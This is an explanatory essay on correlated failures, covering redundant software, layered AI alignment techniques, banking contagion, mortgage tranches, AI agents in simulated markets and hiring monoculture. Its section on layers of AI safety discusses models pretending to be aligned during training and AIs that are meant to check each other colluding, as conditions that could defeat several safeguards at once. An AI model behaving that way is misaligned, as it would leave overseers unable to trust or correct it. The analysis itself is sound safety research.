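A year before the experiment appeared in its full form, two researchers at NASA had shown why programs written separately should be expected to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that particular input is θ(x) squared, so for any single input the failures really are independent. In use, however, nobody knows which input will come next. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both programs fail is

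$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{average of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta$$

The first term is the chance that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so on average separately written programs fail together more often than independent ones would.

Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs are so easy that no program fails, and that a tenth of programs fail on each of the other 1 per cent. An average program then fails once in 1,000 inputs, like one of the cooling pumps. Two programs fail together when a hard input arrives (1 in 100) and both get it wrong (1 in 100), which happens once in 10,000 inputs. This matches the result for the two pumps, even though the programs share no parts, authors or events. A third program helps much more than a third pump did, because it still gets nine out of ten hard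 inputs right, so all three fail together only once in 100,000 inputs. The hard inputs work like the bad weather in the earlier model of ten regions, which raised every region's risk for a year without making any particular region fail.

Eckhardt and Lee give an example, with invented numbers, in which single programs fail on 2 in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, five versions with majority voting would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. But some inputs in the example are harder than others, so reaching that rate takes seventeen versions. If most programmers go wrong on some inputs, adding versions can even make the system less reliable, because a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win on those inputs.

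The theory is about averages over all the programs people might write, so it doesn't rule out a lucky pair whose failures never coincide. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) explains a later result from Littlewood and Miller about teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance in the formula. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Whether using different methods achieves this is an empirical question. Popov and Littlewood think it likely that the covariance will usually be positive, but even then the pair is no worse than if both teams had used equally good versions of one method.

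AI has made it easier to test again whether separately written programs fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Over a million test cases, there were 429 in which at least two of these programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The failures clustered around hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures by two thirds, from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the possible groups of three never failed.

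Using different models helps more than using different languages. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30 per cent when all five programs came from one model.

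### Layers of AI safety

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. A nuclear plant, for example, relies on sound equipment, monitoring to catch faults, and emergency plans in case the monitoring fails too. AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted the idea because no known technique can guarantee that an advanced AI system will behave as its developers intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether the available techniques would fail independently. They begin with the same calculation as the one for the ten regions, but with ten safeguards instead.

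Leonard Dung, a philosopher, and Florian Mai, a machine-learning researcher, examined seven techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards answers that they rate highly.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will turn out better than its supervisor.
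- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- Amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that would explain things and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

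They then listed seven general conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged for each technique whether the condition gave it a "non-negligible chance" of failing. These are the scores in their grid:

| Condition | Techniques prone to fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to bear the cost in money or performance | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
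| Models start pretending to be aligned early in their training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AIs that are meant to check each other collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
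| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five weaknesses, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical scores. All three methods adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of data, and they all need a supervisor who can tell good work from bad. If the work becomes too advanced for the supervisor to judge, all three become less reliable, so combining them adds little protection against that problem.

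Representation engineering differs because it works on the model's internals and doesn't need anyone to judge the model's answers. If developers added it to those three, only early pretence and dangerous generalisation would threaten every layer. Adding debate as well would leave only dangerous generalisation, since debate is supposed to expose a model that is pretending. Scientist AI is the only technique that dangerous generalisation would not threaten, because it would not rely on alignment training.

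The techniques that are easiest to combine are also the most alike. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all fit the way companies build models today. Debate and amplification, by contrast, assume that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, and Scientist AI would need a new design, probably with weaker performance at first. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for that while they are competing with one another, and suggest public funding. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model, or that it can be combined with the other techniques.

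They also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of existing ones. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If a second safeguard fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first also fails, there is a 5 per cent chance that both fail. If the second instead fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, that chance falls to 2 per cent.

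### What the grid can't show

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its scores are two people's judgements. Their written discussion doesn't always match their grid. In the text, they describe high capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI, but it is marked as unclear in the grid. They also write that amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but it is marked as not prone to them in the grid. The text itself is inconsistent about representation engineering, listing only one weakness in one place and two in another. These discrepancies are small, but they affect the techniques that look most different from the rest, and the case for diversity depends on those techniques.

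Dung and Mai chose general conditions that could affect many techniques and left out weaknesses peculiar to one, such as debate's reliance on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. This choice tends to make the techniques look alike. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety testing and legal controls, which work differently from training and might fail at different times. The grid therefore covers only one group of layers and can't show how safe a company's whole set of safeguards would be.

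Most importantly, the grid shows shared weaknesses but doesn't measure how strongly failures are correlated. Suppose a condition has a 10 per cent chance of arising, and three safeguards fail only under that condition, each with a 50 per cent chance, independently of the others. All three then fail together 1.25 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often as if each had failed independently 5 per cent of the time. If the condition instead always defeated every safeguard, all three would fail together 10 per cent of the time. The grid would look the same in both cases, because it records neither how likely a condition is nor how likely a technique is to fail under it. Estimating those probabilities would take an experiment like Knight and Leveson's, with many safeguards tested on the same cases. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI models, including those that judge other models,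 make the same errors, but some of the conditions in the grid concern systems that don't exist yet.

A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection in response to an article in the magazine Foom about the study. The reader thought it pointless to study correlation because an intelligent adversary, unlike a faulty pump, might deliberately cause several failures at once that would never coincide by chance. The article's writer accepted the criticism as valid. It is a good reason not to feel safe merely because two safeguards have different weaknesses, but shared weaknesses still matter because an adversary would have less to do if one condition defeated every layer. The grid also includes pretence and collusion, in which AI systems work against their safeguards. For such systems, an estimate based on accidental failures is best read as the minimum risk.

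## How a local loss spreads through a system

A cascade begins with a local failure. How far it spreads depends mainly on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections. If R is 0.5, each failed bank brings down half a bank on average, so one failure leads to 0.5 more, then 0.25, and so on. These add up to two failures, including the first. In a large system, the average total for any R below one is

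$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

which is 10 failures when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. However long the cascade lasts, it dies out.

If R is 1.5, each round of failures is on average 1.5 times as large as the one before, and about 170 banks have failed after ten rounds. Growth slows only when few banks are left to fail. Because R is an average, a cascade can still end early if the first few banks happen not to bring down any others. In a large network with random links, 42 per cent of cascades end this way, and the remaining cascades bring down about 58 per cent of the banks. If R is 3, a cascade has a 94 per cent chance of spreading widely, and if it does, it brings down about 94 per cent of the banks.

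Small changes in R matter most when R is near one. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 adds between one and two failures to the average cascade. Raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 gives each initial failure about a one-in-six chance of bringing down about a sixth of the system. A regulator with years of records from when R was 0.9 would have seen only local failures. The same arithmetic applies to blackouts, to rumours, and to cheating that AI agents copy from one another.

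### Links that absorb losses and links that spread them

Banks lend to one another, so when one fails, others lose money. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale, in *Financial Contagion* (2000), showed that the pattern of these loans affects how far the damage goes. If the failed bank owes money to many others, each takes a small loss that it can probably bear. If the banks form a ring, in which each owes money to only one other, a single creditor takes the whole loss and may fail in turn.

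Suppose ten banks each have $10 billion of capital, which absorbs losses before a bank fails. One bank fails and leaves its creditors with a loss, which they share equally. Any creditor that loses more than $10 billion also fails and passes the excess on to its own creditors. The table shows how many banks fail in total, including the first.

| Loss to creditors | Ring of ten banks | Two separate groups of five | All ten banks linked |
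|---|---|---|---|
| $45 billion | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 10 | 5 | 10 |

With a loss of $45 billion, linking all the banks works best, because nine creditors lose $5 billion each and survive. In the ring, the loss shrinks by $10 billion at each bank, so four more banks fail before it is small enough for the next one to bear. With a loss of $100 billion, linking all the banks causes all ten to fail, because each creditor's share is $11.1 billion, more than it can bear. The two separate groups do better, since the loss can't reach the second group and falls on the first group's depositors instead.

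Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved a more general version of this result in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015). Dense links between banks keep the losses from small shocks more local and make the system more stable, but beyond a certain size of shock, the same links spread losses more widely and make the system more fragile.

The sociologist Duncan Watts had found a different kind of fragility in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002). In one version of his model, a firm fails when at least 18 per cent of its partners have failed. A firm with five partners or fewer fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent. A firm with six or more can survive the loss of one partner. If firms choose their partners at random, Watts's mathematics gives these values of R for the start of a cascade:

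| Average number of partners | R |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

With very few links, a failure cannot spread far. Adding links gives it more routes, and R rises above one. Once firms average about 5.8 partners, R falls back below one because most firms no longer depend heavily on any single partner. In Watts's model, extra links therefore increase the danger at first and reduce it later, whereas in the banking model they protect against small losses but spread large ones. In both models, the effect of extra links depends on whether the damage reaching each firm is more than it can bear.

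Watts called such networks "robust yet fragile". When the average number of partners is just below 5.8, most shocks die out immediately because they hit firms whose partners can survive the loss of one partner. Occasionally a shock hits a cluster of more vulnerable firms. When those fail, the well-connected firms lose several partners and fail too, and the cascade spreads to almost the whole network. A long record of harmless shocks is therefore poor evidence that the next one will be harmless.

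### Safer banks in a riskier system

Banks can also fail together without owing one another anything, if they hold the same assets. Their failures then have a common cause instead of spreading from one bank to the next. Banks can end up with the same assets because each is trying to make itself safe. Nicholas Beale, Robert May and colleagues studied this conflict between the safety of each bank and the safety of the system in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), using a model whose simplest case has two banks and two assets.

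Suppose there are two banks and two assets. Each year, each asset independently has a 9 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent of its value and a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent. A bank fails if it loses at least a fifth of its holdings. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and there is a 1 per cent chance that both fail.

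Now suppose that both banks put half their money into each asset. An ordinary bad year for one asset costs them only 15 per cent, so they survive. They fail only if both assets have a bad year or if either asset loses 60 per cent, and the chance of that is 2.8 per cent. Each bank is less than a third as likely to fail as before, so each has a strong reason to diversify. But the two banks now hold identical assets and always fail together, so the chance of losing both has risen from 1 to 2.8 per cent.

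With these numbers, diversification is better for society if losing both banks is less than ten times as bad as losing one, and worse if it is more. Losing both might well be that much worse, since after a single failure the surviving bank could take over the failed bank's customers and keep lending. Beale and colleagues found that when joint failure is bad enough, the best arrangement for society is for both banks to diversify but for each to favour a different asset. The regulator's dilemma is that no bank would choose this for itself, because it makes each one slightly more likely to fail.

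The conflict arises because some losses are too large for diversification to absorb. If neither asset could lose more than 30 per cent in a year, two diversified banks would fail only when both assets had a bad year, which happens 1 per cent of the time. Two undiversified banks would fail together just as often, so diversification would have no drawback.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before the 2008 crisis, banks turned risky home loans into securities that investors thought almost perfectly safe. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the method with two bonds. Each pays $1 but has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it pays only if neither bond defaults. The senior tranche pays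 unless both bonds default.

The junior tranche is a weakest-link system, and the senior tranche is an all-must-fail system. If defaults are independent, the junior tranche fails 19 per cent of the time and the senior tranche only 1 per cent, so the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky ones. If the bonds always default together, both tranches fail 10 per cent of the time and the senior one is no safer than the bonds. With a correlation of ρ between the two defaults, the senior tranche's chance of failure is

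$$1\% + 9\% \times \rho$$

or 2.8 per cent at a correlation of 0.2 and 6.4 per cent at 0.6. The expected payment from the whole pool is the same at every correlation. Correlation only moves risk from the junior tranche to the senior one, whose buyers believe that they are avoiding it.

Larger pools produce more securities that look safe. With three independent bonds, the safest of three tranches fails 0.1 per cent of the time and the middle one 2.8 per cent, so two of the three are safer than the bonds. A bank can also pool the junior tranches and repeat the process. Two junior tranches from separate two-bond pools each fail 19 per cent of the time, but if the pools are independent, a new senior tranche backed by the pair fails only 3.6 per cent of the time. Each round relies again on the assumption that losses won't coincide.

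Coval and colleagues tested how much depends on that assumption by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, and the correlation between bonds in the same pool was 0.2. The researchers split each pool into three tranches, then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and split that as well. The middle tranche of the new pool earned the top credit rating, AAA. The rating agency Fitch estimated that corporate bonds with that rating had a 0.19 per cent chance of defaulting within ten years.

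When the researchers raised the correlation to 0.6, this tranche lost a quarter of its expected payment and its rating fell to C, which for corporate bonds meant a 95 per cent chance of default within ten years. The senior tranches of the original 40 pools fell from AAA to the BBB range, but their expected payment hardly changed. Repeating the process caused the extreme sensitivity to correlation.

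By 2006, repackaged tranches of other pools backed 55 per cent of this market by value, up from 2.6 per cent in 1998. Many of the original loans were subprime mortgages, made to people with poor credit. Loans in the same pool often came from the same areas and years, which made them likely to default together. Lending to such borrowers on this scale was new, so the rating agencies had few past defaults from which to estimate the correlation.

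House prices then fell across the United States, and many borrowers owed more than their homes were worth. An index of 20 BBB-rated mortgage securities from early 2007 fell from about 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. During 2007 the rating agency Moody's downgraded 14 per cent of the AAA-rated tranches in its category for repackaged mortgage, credit card and car loans. Twenty-seven of 30 such tranches that the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold in 2007 fell from AAA to junk.

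Besides misjudging correlation, the agencies underestimated how often borrowers would default and how much lenders would lose on each default. In the simulation, doubling the chance of default from 5 to 10 per cent halved the expected payment on the repackaged middle tranche, twice the reduction caused by tripling the correlation. But errors about default rates and correlation are hard to separate in practice, because a national fall in house prices raises the chance of default on every mortgage at once.

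Investors in senior tranches had, in effect, sold insurance against a deep recession, because pooling left them mainly with the risk that all the borrowers shared. Economists call this shared risk "systematic", which *A Review of Micro-Based Systemic Risk Research from Multiple Perspectives* distinguishes from "systemic" risk, the risk that the whole system collapses. In 2008 the first led to the second. Many firms were exposed to the same mortgage losses and weakened at once. Those firms sold assets in a hurry, which started a cascade by pushing down the prices of related assets and causing losses at the firms that held them.

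### How AI could link financial firms

Banks and investment funds now use AI to assess borrowers, detect fraud and manage portfolios. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could make a financial crisis more likely. The report was written for the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system. It starts from five known sources of systemic risk: long-term lending funded by money that firms must repay on demand, shared exposures, links between firms, services with no substitute, and borrowing that magnifies booms and busts. It then assesses which of these each feature of AI could worsen.

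Difficulty in monitoring AI systems affects all five in their assessment. The small number of AI providers and the similarity of AI models each affect four. If many banks rely on the same model, they are likely to hold similar positions and react to news in similar ways, and a flaw in the model would mislead them all. Discovering the flaw could also do damage. People tend to trust an algorithm heavily once they are used to it but abandon it quickly after seeing it make a mistake, so many firms might drop their AI-based positions at the same time.

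Speed could make this worse by leaving less time to intervene. Fast automated trading has already caused "flash crashes", in which prices plunge within minutes, but Cecchetti and colleagues note that prices have quickly recovered and few firms have suffered. They add that similarity is not new, because risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks and four companies supply more than half the market for risk-management systems. They identify possible channels but don't estimate how strong any of them is, and they warn that a feature that worsens two sources of risk could be more dangerous than one that worsens four.

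In November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper warns that banks can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks, because they depend on the same few suppliers of models and cloud computing. If a supplier failed, it would disrupt both a bank that uses its model to detect fraud and a fund that uses the same model to pick shares. Banks that don't use AI could still lose money because of it, since they lend to companies whose businesses it is changing.

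About 20 per cent of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year, and US surveys show above-average use in finance. The conditions for correlated failure are therefore spreading, but adoption figures can't show how a market full of AI agents would behave in a crisis, so researchers have used simulations to study this.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) modelled a stock market in which each investor had an AI agent that formed views about shares, checked the investor's risk and traded. The model used the real returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. In the main version, agents managed 5 per cent of the market. One AI provider served 80.5 per cent of the agents, matching the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026, and different providers' models tended to agree. Half of the agents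 sold shares when prices became more volatile, and 30 per cent halved their holdings after a loss of more than 15 per cent.

These agents' views are only as diverse as those of about two independent investors, however many clients the agents serve. Similarly, a million correlated regions diversified risk only as much as about eleven independent ones. Spreading the agents across a huge number of equally popular providers would raise the number of independent investors only to 3.5, because the models would still tend to agree. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical monograph, likewise treats a shared model as an exposure that adding more agents can't dilute.

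In Kohli's model, relying on one provider usually doesn't make market crashes worse. An agent that rates one share highly buys it and sells others, so agents with the same views crowd into the same companies without selling the market as a whole. Market-wide selling came mostly from the automatic risk rules, which responded to the same volatility on the same day. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, the agents caused a five-day fall of 0.62 per cent when they managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent.

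Concentration did matter when only one provider failed. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider false, pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by 1.05 per cent when that provider served 80 per cent of agents, 0.67 per cent when it served 40 per cent, and 0.19 per cent when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent, whether it had one dominant provider or ten equal ones. Using several providers therefore protects the market against a flaw in one of them but not against an error they all share.

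Kohli also tested remedies, and measured how each changed the worst-case selling:

| Remedy | Change in worst-case selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No detectable change |
| More personal advice for each client | 3% to 6% more |
| Random noise in each agent's views | Up to 12% more |
| Spreading trades over five or ten days | 24% or 36% less |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | 43% to 52% less |
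| Capping agents' trading when it surges | 27% to 59% less |
| Five-day trades, varied settings and a cap together | 63% less |

The remedies worked only when they stopped agents from trading at the same moment; making the agents' opinions more diverse was not enough. Kohli retested the combined remedy under 14 alternative assumptions, and each time it reduced the selling by 59 to 70 per cent at no measurable cost to clients. He also recommends a wider choice of models to reduce crowding into individual shares, but the benefit in his results was small. Diversifying providers reduced crowding by 1 per cent in the main version, which was within the margin of error, and by 5 per cent when agents traded more boldly on their views. More personal advice reduced it by 10 to 15 per cent.

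This model has a cascade threshold too. Falling prices make agents sell, which pushes prices down further. If each 1 per cent fall causes a further fall of κ (kappa) per cent, the total fall is 1/(1−κ) times the first, the same formula as for failing banks. A κ of 0.5 doubles the first fall, and a κ of 0.8 makes it five times as large. But even when Kohli made all agents follow risk rules and assumed that prices reacted more strongly to large sales, he estimated κ at only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6 per cent larger. Most of the damage in the model therefore comes from agents reacting together to the same signal rather than from a runaway cascade.

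In October 1987, as Kohli recounts, institutions managed between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares by formulas that sold as prices fell, and a few of them did much of the selling in that month's crash. In August 2007, funds that had picked similar shares by computer all sold at once. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10 per cent of the market, they deepened a fall of about 40 per cent by 8.6 percentage points. But in a replay of the 2008 crisis, the agents made the market's lowest point slightly higher, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached it.

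The European Systemic Risk Board's researchers fear that similar models will make everyone react alike to news, but in Kohli's simulation similar views do little harm to the market as a whole. His result depends on how he built the agents. Each client has a fixed long-term proportion of money in the stock market, and the agents' opinions are mostly about which stocks to prefer. When he made all the agents pessimistic at once, the market did fall. The agents also follow fixed rules and are not language models, and there are no bonds and no professional traders who might buy when the agents sell. The simulation is stronger evidence for varying the risk rules than for ignoring the concentration of providers.

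### Simulated runs

A run is a cascade among investors. Each person who withdraws money from a bank or fund leaves less for the others and gives them a reason to withdraw too. In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and the bank collapsed. Researchers at the ECB and elsewhere have simulated runs to see whether AI investors would behave the same way.

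*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which action brings the most reward, with large language models, which reason about a description of the situation. Both played investors who held shares in a mutual fund and had to decide whether to cash them in (Anand and colleagues, *Ex Machina*, 2025). The Q-learning investors coordinated well, but they cashed in too often when the fund's assets might default, much as in a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs, but they held different beliefs about what would happen, and their behaviour was harder to predict.

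Language models don't necessarily make safer investors. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes experiments with simulated banks whose depositors were language models. Each bank had fifteen depositors, who decided over twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The banks could have survived if the depositors had stayed, but 27 of 35 failed, including every bank in the tests of four of the seven models. In a similar test, lenders could demand repayment from a company or give it more time, and 29 of 35 companies defaulted.

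The ECB researchers found that language models run on the bank less often than Q-learning programs, and Fu and colleagues tested only language models, so both findings could be right. Fu and colleagues also deliberately set up banks close to the threshold between survival and collapse. In their simulation, each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, which the program then used to decide at random whether that depositor withdrew. If every depositor reported a 5 per cent chance in every round, about seven of the fifteen would have left by the end, although none was likely to leave in any given round. The 77 per cent failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often real banks would fail with AI depositors.

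The comparison between remedies is more informative because the banks were otherwise the same. When depositors could form a coalition whose members agreed not to withdraw without notice, the number of failed banks fell from 27 to 9. Paying depositors to stay also helped, but across all the experiments, about half as many participants committed early with payments as with coalitions. Early commitments mattered most because a depositor who has agreed to stay can't join the next round of withdrawals, so each withdrawal is less likely to cause another.

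## When many decision-makers follow the same rule

A group can judge far better than any of its members, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet described the classic case in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. As the jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches 1. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a jury of three and 98 per cent of the time in a jury of 101. In a jury of 1,001, the majority would get fewer than one question in a billion wrong.

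This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, requires judges to err independently, which real judges rarely do. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Hiring algorithms learn from overlapping data, so they are likely to share errors too.

The cost of correlation follows from the variance formula for the ten regions, with voters in place of regions. If every pair of voters has a correlation of ρ, the average of n votes scatters as widely as the average of this many independent ones:

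$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as ten independent voters. Statisticians call this the effective number of voters. It can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so adding another million voters would barely help.

| Voters | Correlation 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
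| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number is only a guide to how often the majority will be wrong. Suppose a thousand voters are right 60 per cent of the time on average, but some questions are harder for all of them, as in the beta-binomial model. With a correlation of 0.1, their majority is wrong about 26 per cent of the time, close to the 27 per cent for ten independent voters. Now suppose they vote independently on nine questions out of ten and all copy one person on the tenth. The correlation is still 0.1, but their majority is wrong only 4 per cent of the time.

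### Sensible copying

People often copy one another for good reasons. For example, a line of farmers might decide, one after another, whether to plant a new seed. Each has run a small trial that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. They can see what earlier farmers chose but not their trial results. A farmer whose evidence is evenly balanced trusts his own trial.

The first farmer follows his trial. If the second farmer makes the same choice, the third can infer that both trials pointed the same way. Even if his own trial pointed the other way, two results outweigh one, so he copies them. His choice therefore reveals nothing about his trial, and the fourth farmer is in the same position as he was. Everyone after that copies too, so the remaining trials don't affect anyone's choice.

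Economists call this an information cascade. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described it in 1992, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reviews later research. In the example, copying takes over after about four farmers on average, and the farmers settle on the wrong seed 31 per cent of the time, however long the line is. If 1,001 farmers had pooled their trial results, they would have chosen wrongly less than once in a billion times. Each farmer who copies is still more likely to be right than if he had trusted his own trial. But because the consensus is based on so few trials, one good public experiment could overturn it.

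Pooling results has a drawback when people learn only about the options they choose. If everyone sees the same record and picks whatever has done best so far, an unlucky early run can make them all abandon the better option, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a population with a single shared record is more likely to miss the better of two options than one divided into groups with separate records. They add that the risk is smaller if some people have unusual tastes or enjoy taking risks, or if platforms deliberately try less promising options, as most large ones do.

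### Two firms and one algorithm

People usually worry that something unexpected will make a shared algorithm fail for everyone at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can also do harm when nothing unexpected happens, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own interviewers or an algorithm available to both. The two firms' interviewers are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than the interviewers, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

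Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. The interviewers rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. (The example uses the Mallows model, one of the standard ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan consider. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a ranking by 0.5 for an interviewer and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

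| The firm uses | Its rival uses interviewers | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| The algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Yet when both use it, each hire is worth $123,600 on average, compared with $124,100 if both keep their interviewers. Game theorists compare such cases to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

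The loss comes from the second hire. Switching to the algorithm raises the average value of the first hire by about $4,300, because the algorithm is more accurate. But the firm that hires second now has to take the runner-up from the same ranking, whereas its own interviewers would sometimes spot an excellent candidate the first firm had overlooked. The average value of the second hire therefore falls by about $5,400, and the chance that neither firm hires the best candidate rises from 11.6 to 12.7 per cent.

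Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

- If two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second candidate in the same ranking. This makes a fresh opinion worth having.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since good candidates are then more likely to remain.

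Under these conditions, however accurate humans are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though their combined result is worse. The Mallows model always meets the conditions, but other models don't. In one of them, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, the second firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

The effect is also small. In the example, the paradox arises only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. Above that range, its accuracy makes up for the lost second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4 per cent and another, with three firms, where it is about 0.2 per cent. According to Hedden and Raghavan, later work shows that when firms can choose among shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires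 is always at least half of the best possible, and usually much closer to the best. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) adds that results can improve greatly if firms use the shared ranking strategically instead of just following it.

### Refused by everyone

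Averages can hide what happens to individuals. If three employers each wrongly reject two of ten good candidates, the harm is much worse when they all reject the same two. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all systems fail the same person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \dots \times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

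A value of 1 means that shared failures are as common as chance would produce, and higher values mean that the systems tend to fail the same people.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the idea to commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared three systems on each of eleven datasets of speech, text or faces, and in every dataset all three failed together more often than independence would predict. Their published error rates give these values for four of the datasets:

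| Dataset | Expected to fail in all three | Actually failed in all three | H | Share of the best system's errors that the other two also made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (reviews) | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 | 32% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 | 59% |
| WAIMAI (reviews) | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 0.004% | 1.0% | About 260 | 53% |

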